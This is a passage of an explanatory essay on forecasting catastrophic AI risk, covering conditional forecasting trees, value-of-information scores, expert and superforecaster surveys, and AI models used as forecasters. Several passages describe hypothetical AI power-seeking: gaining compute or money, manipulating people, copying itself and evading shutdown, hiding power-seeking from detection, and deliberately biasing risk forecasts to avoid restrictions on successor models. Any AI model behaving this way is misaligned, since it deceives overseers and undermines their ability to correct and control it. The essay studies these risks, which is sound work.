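McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, turned ideas like this into forecasting questions. One expert they interviewed suggested a warning sign: power-seeking behaviour that leads to conflict and makes people shut an AI system down. The researchers' version asks whether all of the following will happen by 2050:

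- An AI system autonomously does at least one of seven things: obtains a large amount of computing power, opens or takes over a bank account or cryptocurrency wallet, tries to manipulate people into acting for it, breaks into the controls of infrastructure or a factory, seizes or interferes with weapons, copies itself or evades attempts to restrain it, or engages in hacking.
- Its developers then try to disable or destroy it, by choice or because a regulator makes them.
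- The system cost at least $5 million to develop.

A judge could settle most of this from news reports and company statements. But the answer could be "yes" even when little is wrong. For example, a developer who scrapped a system because it tried to trick a tester might meet the criteria even if the system was never used outside the laboratory. The cost threshold excludes only small projects. The researchers mention AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, which cost an estimated $35 million to train in 2017.

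The answer in 2050 could also be "no" even if AI systems do seek power. Developers might not notice the behaviour, or might keep a profitable system running despite it. It wouldn't count if a bank shut down a rogue system it had bought from another company, because the developers themselves have to act. Carlsmith expects more capable systems to be better at predicting which attempts to gain power people would detect, so visible failures could become rarer even if nobody has fixed the underlying problem.

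Carlsmith warned that too much precision would narrow the scenarios in this way. His Power-Seeking premise requires a trillion dollars of damage, but it applies regardless of who tries to stop the systems, or whether anyone does. The forecasting question includes far smaller incidents and leaves out some far larger ones, so its probability can't simply replace the premise's in his chain.

McCaslin and colleagues' question writers tried to limit such losses. They compared several versions of each idea and imagined cases where each would give the wrong answer. They also considered how easily a judge could settle the question and how much a forecaster would have to keep in mind. These aims conflict because every clause that rules out a wrong answer makes the question longer and harder to forecast.

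Another approach is to keep the vague idea and name a judge to decide whether it has come true. One expert's warning sign was the arrival of the planning, strategically aware systems described in Carlsmith's Possibility premise. The resulting question is whether, by 2030, Carlsmith will say he is at least 90% confident that such a system exists. A panel of experts would replace him if he were unavailable. This keeps nearly all of the original meaning, but forecasters must predict Carlsmith's opinion as well as the progress of AI.

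Components tied to a test are easier to forecast. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, experts' estimate of epidemic risk depended on whether language models could match top virologists on a set of laboratory problems. Researchers can check this by giving a model the same problems.

Sometimes an event close to the one described in a forecasting question doesn't meet the question's criteria. A survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. That did not meet the criteria, because Anthropic had already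 released both models. The question stayed open, even though the suspension was important evidence about the underlying component, whether governments will step in.

### How much an answer would change someone's mind

A question can have perfect resolution criteria and still be useless for estimating the top event. The *value of information* measures how far a person expects the answer to move their estimate. Call the top event U and the event in the question C. McCaslin and colleagues calculate:

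VOI = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))

D measures how far a new probability q is from the old probability p. Statisticians call it the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D is zero if an answer would leave the estimate unchanged. The formula weights each possible answer by how likely the forecaster thinks it is.

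The most informative answer possible would reveal whether U itself will happen. For someone who initially gives U a probability of p, that answer is worth −p × log(p) − (1 − p) × log(1 − p). Dividing a question's value by this maximum gives a percentage, which makes it easier to compare people who start from very different estimates.

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and considers two questions with these made-up probabilities:

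| Event | Chance it happens | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic but almost impossible | 0.01% | 50% | 0.995% | 0.3% |
| Less dramatic but plausible | 20% | 3% | 0.5% | 6.9% |

The first event would multiply the forecaster's estimate of the risk by fifty, but they are almost certain that it won't happen, and their estimate would barely change if it didn't. The second event would only triple the estimate, yet it scores about 24 times as high, partly because the forecaster would halve their estimate if it didn't happen.

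A question about a rare event can still score well if much of the total risk depends on that event. One superforecaster in the study put the risk of human extinction from AI at 0.1%, and gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would be shutting large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, the internet or other parts of ordinary life. If that happened, they would raise their estimate of extinction risk to 10%. Multiplying 0.5% by 10% gives 0.05%, so half of this person's total risk came from futures in which the event occurs, and the question scored 25% of the maximum. By comparison, the almost impossible event in the table accounts for 0.5% of the total risk and the plausible one for 60%.

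A score of 5% can represent a large change of mind. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues give an example of a question that scores about 5%. Someone puts the risk at 25% and sees a one-in-five chance of an event that would lower their estimate to 6.2%. If the event didn't happen, their estimate would rise to 29.7%.

The formula doesn't account for when a question resolves. A question that resolves in 2070 can score higher than one that resolves in 2030, although by 2070 it may be too late to act. It also doesn't account for whether the answer would change a decision. An answer could double a funder's estimate of the risk without changing which project the funder thinks is best.

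### Questions from interviews

McCaslin and colleagues wanted to know whether careful interviews would produce more informative questions than the ones people already forecast online. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability for the top event, human extinction (defined as a population below 5,000) caused by AI by 2100. They then named events along the way that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability a lot. The result was a *conditional tree*, a simplified Bayesian network in which each event raises or lowers the chance of the next.

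The team turned the interviews into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each one, and the team used these ratings, along with others from people who knew the experts' views, to choose a shortlist. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. The team ended up with full ratings for 13 of its own questions and for ten popular ones from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets.

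Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones from the platforms. For later dates the ratio was eleven, but that difference could more easily have been due to chance. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question. The best platform question, on whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, scored 0.28% of the maximum. Popular questions about AI-made films and language models playing chess scored close to zero.

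The comparison favours the interviews in two ways. Platform users choose questions that interest them, and few of those questions are meant as clues to extinction. Most of the 13 interview questions had also done well in the quick ratings, some of which came from the same eight people, so the researchers were comparing the best interview questions with the most popular platform questions.

A single answer also has a large effect on the result. The question about people being shut out of ordinary life averaged 3.6%, but that includes the superforecaster whose answers gave it 25%, and the other seven averaged about 0.5%. Without that one answer, the ninefold advantage falls to roughly sixfold. The researchers kept such answers because an outlier among eight people may represent a real minority in a larger group. That is reasonable, but it means the order of the questions could easily change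 with different forecasters. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.

The researchers also surveyed 11 experts who were worried about AI, each of whom rated only some of the questions. The table shows average scores as a percentage of the maximum.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems unintentionally kill over a million people, and the world's response does little to prevent a repeat (2050) | 6.3% | not asked |
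| AI systems shut many people out of ordinary life (2030) | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Developers try to disable a power-seeking AI system (2050) | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Specialists judge that making an extinction-level pathogen is, or will be, possible and fairly cheap (2030) | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Spending on AI computing is high, alignment looks very hard, and politicians pay too little attention (2070) | 0.5% | 10.2% |
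| No AI system is both generally capable and aligned (2070) | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The superforecasters' best question scored only about 6% of the maximum. The experts gave two questions higher scores, but both resolve in 2070. On average, the experts found the questions for 2050 and later about nine times as informative as those for 2030 (5.9% against 0.63%).

The two groups would even draw opposite conclusions from the same answer. If there were no capable and aligned AI system by 2070, the experts would raise their estimate of extinction risk by about half. The superforecasters would lower theirs by about a fifth, possibly because they would take it as a sign that nobody had built AI that capable. Anyone using this question as a public warning sign would have to explain which reading they meant.

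All these scores are rough because there were so few participants. The experts were all worried about extinction and the superforecasters were all sceptical, so the study can't show whether they rated questions differently because of their training or their opinions about AI. The superforecasters also found conditional forecasts hard. Their first answers often implied a higher probability for extinction and the warning sign together than for extinction overall, which is impossible.

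The method is also expensive, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews, fewer questions, and help from language models. There is a little evidence that using language models could work. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a forum post, describes a small 2023 contest in which people rated questions without knowing who or what had written them. On average, they rated questions from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 as more informative than those from the human participants.

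### Why the answers in 2030 won't settle the argument

Rosenberg and colleagues used the same measure to study a disagreement about AI risk. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about the risk. The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median time spent was 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the concerned experts. The top event was existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

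Between the start and the end, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. It is not clear that the discussions caused even that fall. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention that politicians and the public had given AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The participants looked for questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR, a research group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted real demonstrations more than theoretical arguments. The concerned group would be reassured if several more years of progress passed without these abilities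 appearing.

The researchers paired each sceptic with each concerned participant and calculated how far the answer should narrow the gap between them. For the median pair, the gap would shrink by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Answers to questions on popular topics, such as AI's near-term effect on the economy, would narrow it less.

This is partly because a large disagreement is unlikely to depend on any single question. The Forecasting Research Institute points out in its summary of the project that if people expected one answer to bring them much closer, they would already disagree less. Several questions will resolve by 2030, and together they may close more of the gap than any one would alone. But their effects can't simply be added up, because the answers will overlap. An AI system that can evade shutdown, for example, is probably good at other things too. The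 researchers also did not ask how people would respond to combinations of answers.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought that AI would probably outperform humans cognitively in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group). But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause one of a wider set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, including huge population losses and very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. So most of the sceptics thought that AI was dangerous, but that the danger was further away and less likely to kill everyone than the concerned group believed.

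The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond to the danger. Each of these disagreements would be hard to settle by 2030.

Some of the disagreement went beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the institute's summary suggested that this may be due to the group's position rather than the people who hold it, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it would happen. Either way, a decomposition like Carlsmith's is an argument with several steps, so it may do little to persuade the people who most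 doubt its conclusion.

Another highly informative question was whether members of a participant's own group would change their minds about AI risk. A survey could easily settle this, but the answer would contain new information about AI only if somebody had learned something independently instead of waiting for others in the group to change their minds.

### The forecasts as of 2026

The most recent large set of expert forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute. In the ninth wave, between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the institute asked experts about an AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts answered for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical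 tasks.

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a website where language models forecast a similar event. AIRO uses four of the highest-scoring models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, and publishes the median of their answers, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The first four were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

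| Forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| LEAP experts, no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AIRO's four models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' median forecast is five times as high in the rapid-progress scenario as in the slow one for both 2050 and 2100, and about twelve times as high for 2030. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed more about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a tenth of humanity had died.

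LEAP also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups thought that if it happens, there is an even chance it will happen by 2035. Superforecasters, who tend to give low estimates of extinction, were therefore slightly more confident than the experts that AI would cause harm on this scale. This fits their answers on Carlsmith's premises, where they thought a trillion-dollar failure was possible but very unlikely to grow into a permanent loss of human power.

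The smaller event would come early enough to serve as a warning, but it wouldn't tell people much about the larger one. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity by 2050 would also meet the lower threshold. If one person held both of the experts' median views, 62% for the smaller event and 2% for the larger, learning that the smaller event had happened would raise the 2% only to about 3.2%. The forecasters most often expected the smaller event to come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. An accident at a power station would meet the criteria but wouldn't be evidence about whether AI systems seek power.

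Some of LEAP's other questions can be checked every year. In 2025, Americans reported to the FBI that they had lost nearly $21 billion to cyber-enabled crime. The median expert expected this figure to reach $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow through 2030 and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the forecasts are $46 billion and $70 billion. A figure near $31 billion for 2026 would be weak evidence for the rapid scenario, since other things affect crime and people don't report every loss, but we would have it decades before the question about the top event is answered.

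AIRO's median forecast for 2050 is 6%, three times the LEAP experts' 2%. Its four models ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The other two must have averaged 6%, so neither was below 4.5%, and the average of all four is 5.25%. Even if the four models agreed, that would be weaker evidence than agreement among four independent forecasters, because companies train their models on much of the same text. None of this shows how accurate language models or experts are on such questions, and nobody can check the forecasts for 2050 yet.

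Automation makes it possible to ask hundreds of questions and repeat them whenever the news changes. AIRO also links the risk to a result that people will know within six months of the forecast, the top score on the Epoch index in March 2027. In September the models' median forecast for that score was 176. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, which leaves a one-in-four chance of a higher score, the estimated risk of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. Applied to the overall estimate of 0.47%, that gives about 0.67%, a modest increase.

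### Putting conditional forecasts back together

If a set of scenarios covers every possibility without overlapping, a forecaster can calculate the total risk by multiplying the probability of each scenario by the risk in it and adding up the results:

P(U) = P(scenario 1) × P(U given scenario 1) + P(scenario 2) × P(U given scenario 2) + …

The combined probability may not match the forecaster's first guess. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes an expert who starts at 10%, thinks about one related event, and gets 13% after combining the answers. The difference shows that the expert's beliefs were inconsistent, but the formula doesn't show which ones to change.

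McCaslin and colleagues tried this with four of the superforecasters' most informative questions, the first four in the table of scores. Seven superforecasters estimated the probability of each of the 16 possible combinations of yes-or-no answers, and the risk of extinction if that combination came about. Their combined estimates gave a total extinction risk of 0.94%. The risk would be 10.7 times as high, or about 10%, if all four events happened, and about 0.3% if none did.

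In the main survey, months earlier, the superforecasters' average had been only 0.25%. Most of the seven had not changed their overall estimates, but one had raised theirs from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%. Those two may have been reacting to the news, or thinking through the combinations may have changed their minds.

Combining the published medians of a group is less reliable. If progress could only be slow or rapid, the LEAP experts' medians for 2050 (1% under slow progress, 5% under rapid progress and 2% overall) would imply a 25% chance of rapid progress. Their medians for 2100 (2%, 10% and 5%) would imply a 37.5% chance. These two chances should be equal, because both scenarios describe AI in 2030, whichever date the catastrophe question uses.

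Some of the mismatch may come from worlds between the slow and the rapid one. But medians can fail to add up even when there are only two scenarios and every forecaster is consistent. Imagine three people who all put the risk at 1% if progress is slow:

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if rapid | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 10% | 1.9% |
| Second | 50% | 2% | 1.5% |
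| Third | 90% | 5% | 4.6% |
| Median | 50% | 5% | 1.9% |

Combining the median answers gives 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 5% = 3%, but the median total is 1.9%. The 3% combines the second person's chance of rapid progress with the third person's estimate of the risk, so it isn't anybody's forecast. Mixing different people's answers may also be why the superforecasters' medians for Carlsmith's premises didn't multiply to their overall estimate.

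Taking the average of each column instead of the median wouldn't solve the problem. In this example, the column averages would give about 3.3%, while the average of the three totals is about 2.7%. It is safer to do the calculation for each person first and then summarise the results. The Forecasting Research Institute did this to estimate how much of all catastrophic risk this century comes from AI. It calculated the share implied by each LEAP respondent's answers and then took the median, which for the experts was 67% if AI progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow.

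## Can the forecasts and the models behind them be checked?

A forecaster's answers can be consistent with each other and still be wrong, so they also need to be compared with events. A decomposition has three things to check: the forecasts for individual components, the links between components, and the total. Many component forecasts can be checked against events within a few years.

Links are harder to check because each one is a claim about what happens if something else happens first. For example, the superforecasters' 5% for Disempowerment applies only if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. By the group's own figures, there is about a 10% chance of that by 2070, so we will probably never be able to test the 5%, and if we can, the result will come too late to be useful. The total risk is even harder to check, because a forecaster who put it at 1% and one who put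 it at 30% would both expect humanity to reach 2070 without a catastrophe.

### How forecasts of components have turned out

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 provides one of the best records. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast events of the next few years and the long-run risk of human extinction. By 2025, when its organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The table shows the probability each group gave to four results that AI systems later achieved.

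| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four surprises may amount to a single mistake, since AI systems that get better at mathematics usually get better at exams too. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 of seeing all four. Even if the results always came together, the chance could be no higher than the lowest of the four figures, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. So the superforecasters were badly wrong about AI progress on either assumption, and the experts less so.

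Both groups overestimated progress in some technologies, so they did not underestimate technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they expected machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air to capture at least thirty times as much as the machines actually did.

Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, though not enough to beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favors such rules.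 A rule that always predicts no change will seem accurate until something changes, so its success is no reason to dismiss the risk of a catastrophe.

The organisers had hoped to learn whose long-run estimates to trust. They found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risk, so neither side can claim that the better forecasters agree with it. More questions from the tournament will resolve in 2030.

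Some decisions depend on which forecasters one believes. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) asked whether faster science is worth having if it also brings engineered pandemics sooner. He calculated from the tournament's forecasts that the experts' estimate of annual extinction risk was 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, the experts' estimate implies that anyone who values the long-run future at more than 100 years of present-day welfare should not want to speed up science. With the superforecasters' estimate, that threshold is far higher.

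Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI's test results. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most experts expected AI to match the virologists on the biorisk study's test of laboratory problems only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. A year later, the institute's panel forecast the longest software task that any AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey had closed, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

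When the question was how much AI would help people in practice, the error went the other way. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned some of them to use language models as well as the internet. Before the results were in, 77 forecasters predicted them, as Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*

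| Novices who completed all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters' median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the two groups were about the same size, the results work out to roughly five successes without AI and four with it. A trial with so few successes could easily miss a moderate benefit, and this one tested models from mid-2025. But it doesn't support the large benefit that most of the forecasters expected. The superforecasters, who had done worse than the experts at predicting AI test scores, came closest to the trial's result.

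A known bias in one component may have little effect on the total. Suppose the superforecasters' 80% for Carlsmith's Possibility premise is too low because they underestimate AI progress. Raising it to 100% would increase the product of their medians only from 0.21% to 0.26%. Faster progress could also raise the later components by leaving less time to contain a failure, but no test score can show by how much.

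### Testing the links

Parry and colleagues also asked how the trial should affect estimates of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. When the 65 people who answered the second survey learned the results, their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median rose to 0.7% when the forecasters considered a future trial in which 25% of novices succeed with AI and 5% without it.

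Active Site can repeat its trial to find out whether newer models raise novices' success fivefold. But no trial can show that such a rise should roughly double the risk of an outbreak, because that risk also depends on how many people want to cause one, whether they can get materials, and how quickly health authorities respond.

The trial does cast doubt on whether a model's test scores show how much it helps novices in practice. By the time of Active Site's trial, a model had matched the virologists' test results, an achievement that the experts in the biorisk study had associated with a much higher risk of an epidemic. But the novices with AI did no better than those without it. These findings are compatible, because troubleshooting on paper differs from working at a laboratory bench, and a trained biologist might benefit more than a novice.

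Links between a policy and its effects raise a further problem, because governments may adopt a policy such as DNA screening only after something has gone wrong. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, suggest asking what would happen if the government introduced the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. But if the government doesn't do this, the forecast can't be checked against what happens.

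Researchers can study how well people and AI models answer such questions in a simulated world they can rerun. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. A researcher can reload a saved game, change one decision and see how the outcomes differ. This gives a true answer to compare with the forecast. However, a forecaster who understands cause and effect in Freeciv may not understand it in AI policy.

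### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Karger and colleagues also tested a way to reward careful forecasts on questions whose answers won't be known in time to score them. In *reciprocal scoring*, the organisers divide forecasters with good records into two separate teams. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and the smaller the squared error, the larger the prize. The organisers can score a forecast about 2100 as soon as both teams have answered.

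Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing might coordinate on an easy answer. Imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero, all copy 100 million from a quick search, or all do serious modelling and arrive at 500 million. Once they have settled on one of these answers, nobody gains by changing theirs alone. But if they know that one of them will always do the serious modelling, and expect careful work to lead everyone to the same figure, the others can win only by doing it too. The method therefore requires forecasters with good records and a reputation to protect.

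In a randomised experiment, people scored this way were as accurate as people scored on real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with neither incentive. Karger and colleagues then had teams of superforecasters rank 13 possible US policies by their effect on Covid-19 deaths. The researchers judge that the teams' recommendations stand up well in hindsight.

The experiment needed questions with known answers, so it can't show that the method works for forecasts about the end of the century. Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using what they alone know. A forecaster in 2022 who had good reasons to expect an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 would have scored best by ignoring those reasons and guessing close to the superforecasters' 2.3%. Large teams that share information reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance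 of finding a fact, the chance that all 50 miss it is 0.5%. But sharing doesn't help if everyone reasons from the same mistaken assumption.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions". They propose asking for both kinds of forecast on every long-range question and comparing the two on questions that eventually resolve. Until that comparison can be made, a good reciprocal score on extinction risk is evidence that someone worked carefully and understands what other good forecasters think.

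### AI models as forecasters

AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute compares the two on ForecastBench, a constantly renewed set of questions drawn from prediction platforms and from data series such as economic statistics. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026 a system from Cassi AI became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on the platform questions. The difference was well within the range of chance, so the institute describes the result as parity. Cassi's system uses a kind of decomposition. It generates smaller questions and searches for information on each, then combines several models' forecasts.

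The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects to the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It says those forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although superforecasters do better in teams. It also suspects some AI systems of copying market prices. An earlier model's answers correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The copier line*, an analysis of 527 ForecastBench entries, found that 437 were significantly less accurate than repeating the market price.

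Later evidence makes it hard to attribute the parity to an outdated human baseline. On September 5, 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to humans and AI, for the first time, and AI systems also came second and fifth, as the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports. One of the companies involved had made a 6% return since June by betting where its AI disagreed with the market, which it couldn't have done by copying prices.

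Estimating AI risk in steps requires more than answering ordinary forecasting questions. Each later step assumes the earlier ones, so a forecaster has to work out what those assumptions imply. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models on conditional questions, about a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* came out, the models did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts interviewed for that article expected gradual improvement but thought the models were still behind superforecasters. They also said that asking a model to assume very fast AI progress doesn't work well, because the model raises its estimates on every question about AI instead of adjusting each one for what the assumption implies.

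AI forecasters have also been as bad as humans at predicting AI progress. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would that year solve one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous questions in mathematics. Astral Codex Ten counts this among the forecasts that underestimated AI. Some experts regard the run of underestimates since 2022 as one large, correlated error that may not continue. Others suspect that starting from past rates of change works badly for AI, although it works well on most subjects.

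Jackson and colleagues add that using AI models to estimate AI risk is circular. On the forecasting institute's AIRO website, for example, leading AI models estimate the danger from systems much like themselves. Any gap in what the models learned in training may affect both the danger and the estimate of it. More capable models might also recognise when people are using them to assess AI risk, and bias their answers. A model could give low figures to avoid restrictions on its successors, and there is no record of catastrophes to check those figures against.

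AI estimates can match those of human experts and still be wrong. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), Lorenz and Fritz used panels of language models to estimate risk, which cut the time needed from months to minutes. In one comparison, an AI panel was closer to a human panel than two human panels were to each other. But if the human experts are too optimistic, a panel that imitates them perfectly will be too. Agreement also varies by task. For example, SaferAI's simulated experts expected far less uplift for ransomware gangs than its human experts did. Jackson and colleagues favour combining AI estimates with human oversight, partly because officials may not accept a machine's figure even when it is more accurate.

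### Partial checks on a risk model

An insurer can compare a model of flood risk with decades of flood records. Nobody can do this for AI catastrophes, and waiting until it becomes possible would defeat the purpose of the models. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop discussed several checks that don't need a catastrophe.

One way to check a model is *backtesting*, which means running it on a past period and comparing its output with what happened. A ransomware model, for example, should roughly reproduce the losses of earlier years. The comparison is difficult because damage estimates vary widely between sources, and databases of software flaws rarely record whether AI played a part in an attack. As criminals come to use AI routinely, attacks without AI that could serve as a baseline also become harder to find. Even a model that reproduces the losses of 2023 could be wrong about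 the effects of AI that didn't exist then.

In a *sensitivity analysis*, the modeller varies one input at a time to see which errors would matter. In the earlier example with two routes, the total risk was 4.9%. Halving or doubling the chance that an attack works changes it to 3.9% or 6.8%. Doing the same to the chance that the emergency response fails changes it to 2.4% or 9.8%, so an error in that input would distort the total more. Some AI risk models are so sensitive that their conclusions change across the plausible range of an input, which is worth checking before publishing a single figure.

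Modellers can also check whether the components rank the same in importance when different experts supply the numbers. Workshop participants suggested measuring importance with Shapley values. A component's Shapley value is its average contribution to the result over all the orders in which the modeller could add the components. If the ranking stays the same, the model is stable in this respect, but it could still leave out the most dangerous route.

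Experiments can check individual parts of a model. A developer might measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers with a task, and compare the result with the model's existing figure before replacing it. For example, the forecasters committed themselves to 27% before Active Site's trial, so everyone could see how far off they were. If they had waited for the result and then adjusted their models, nobody would have learned how much to trust their other estimates.

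Using several models of the same risk can reveal which assumptions matter, because analysts can trace a disagreement between two models to a particular step. Weather forecasters also use several models, and they give the most weight to those with the best record. They can do this because they can check every model against the weather daily. For AI catastrophes, the weights would have to come from judgement.

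The workshop participants also recommended keeping a list of every assumption in a model, with the evidence for it and how confident the modellers are in it. The modellers can then see which numbers to revisit when a more capable AI system comes out or criminals adopt a new method. This makes it easier to notice when a model has become wrong, though it doesn't show that the model was accurate to begin with.

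### The case against using the totals in policy

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base decisions on these figures at all, because a government has to justify its policies to the people they disadvantage. If it restricts the release of open AI models, for instance, it owes those who benefit from the models a better reason than a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting in general, or to researchers or companies using the estimates, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. They republished the essay in autumn 2026 with a preface saying that they consider the latest estimates no more rigorous than those of 2024.

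Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways for a forecaster to persuade a sceptic. One is to argue from past cases. An insurer, for example, can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Statisticians call such a group a *reference class*. Forecasters have suggested several reference classes for extinction by AI, including extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

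Another way to get a probability is to deduce it from a reliable theory. In one story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out what the man is looking for and how many places he has left to look. For asteroid strikes, physics and past observations support a real estimate. There is no comparable theory of how societies develop and control AI.

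That leaves subjective judgement, which a sceptic has no reason to accept from people without a record on events of this kind. Success on ordinary questions is a weak substitute, because it is little evidence of skill with very small probabilities. The difference between a 1% and a 0.1% risk of extinction could decide a policy, but it is hard to test which forecast is better. Suppose one forecaster gives 1% to each of 100 unrelated disasters, another gives 0.1%, and none of the disasters happens. This doesn't show that the first forecaster was wrong, because if the true probability were 1%, there would still be a 37% chance of no disasters. It would take about 300 such questions, all without a disaster, to bring that chance below 5%.

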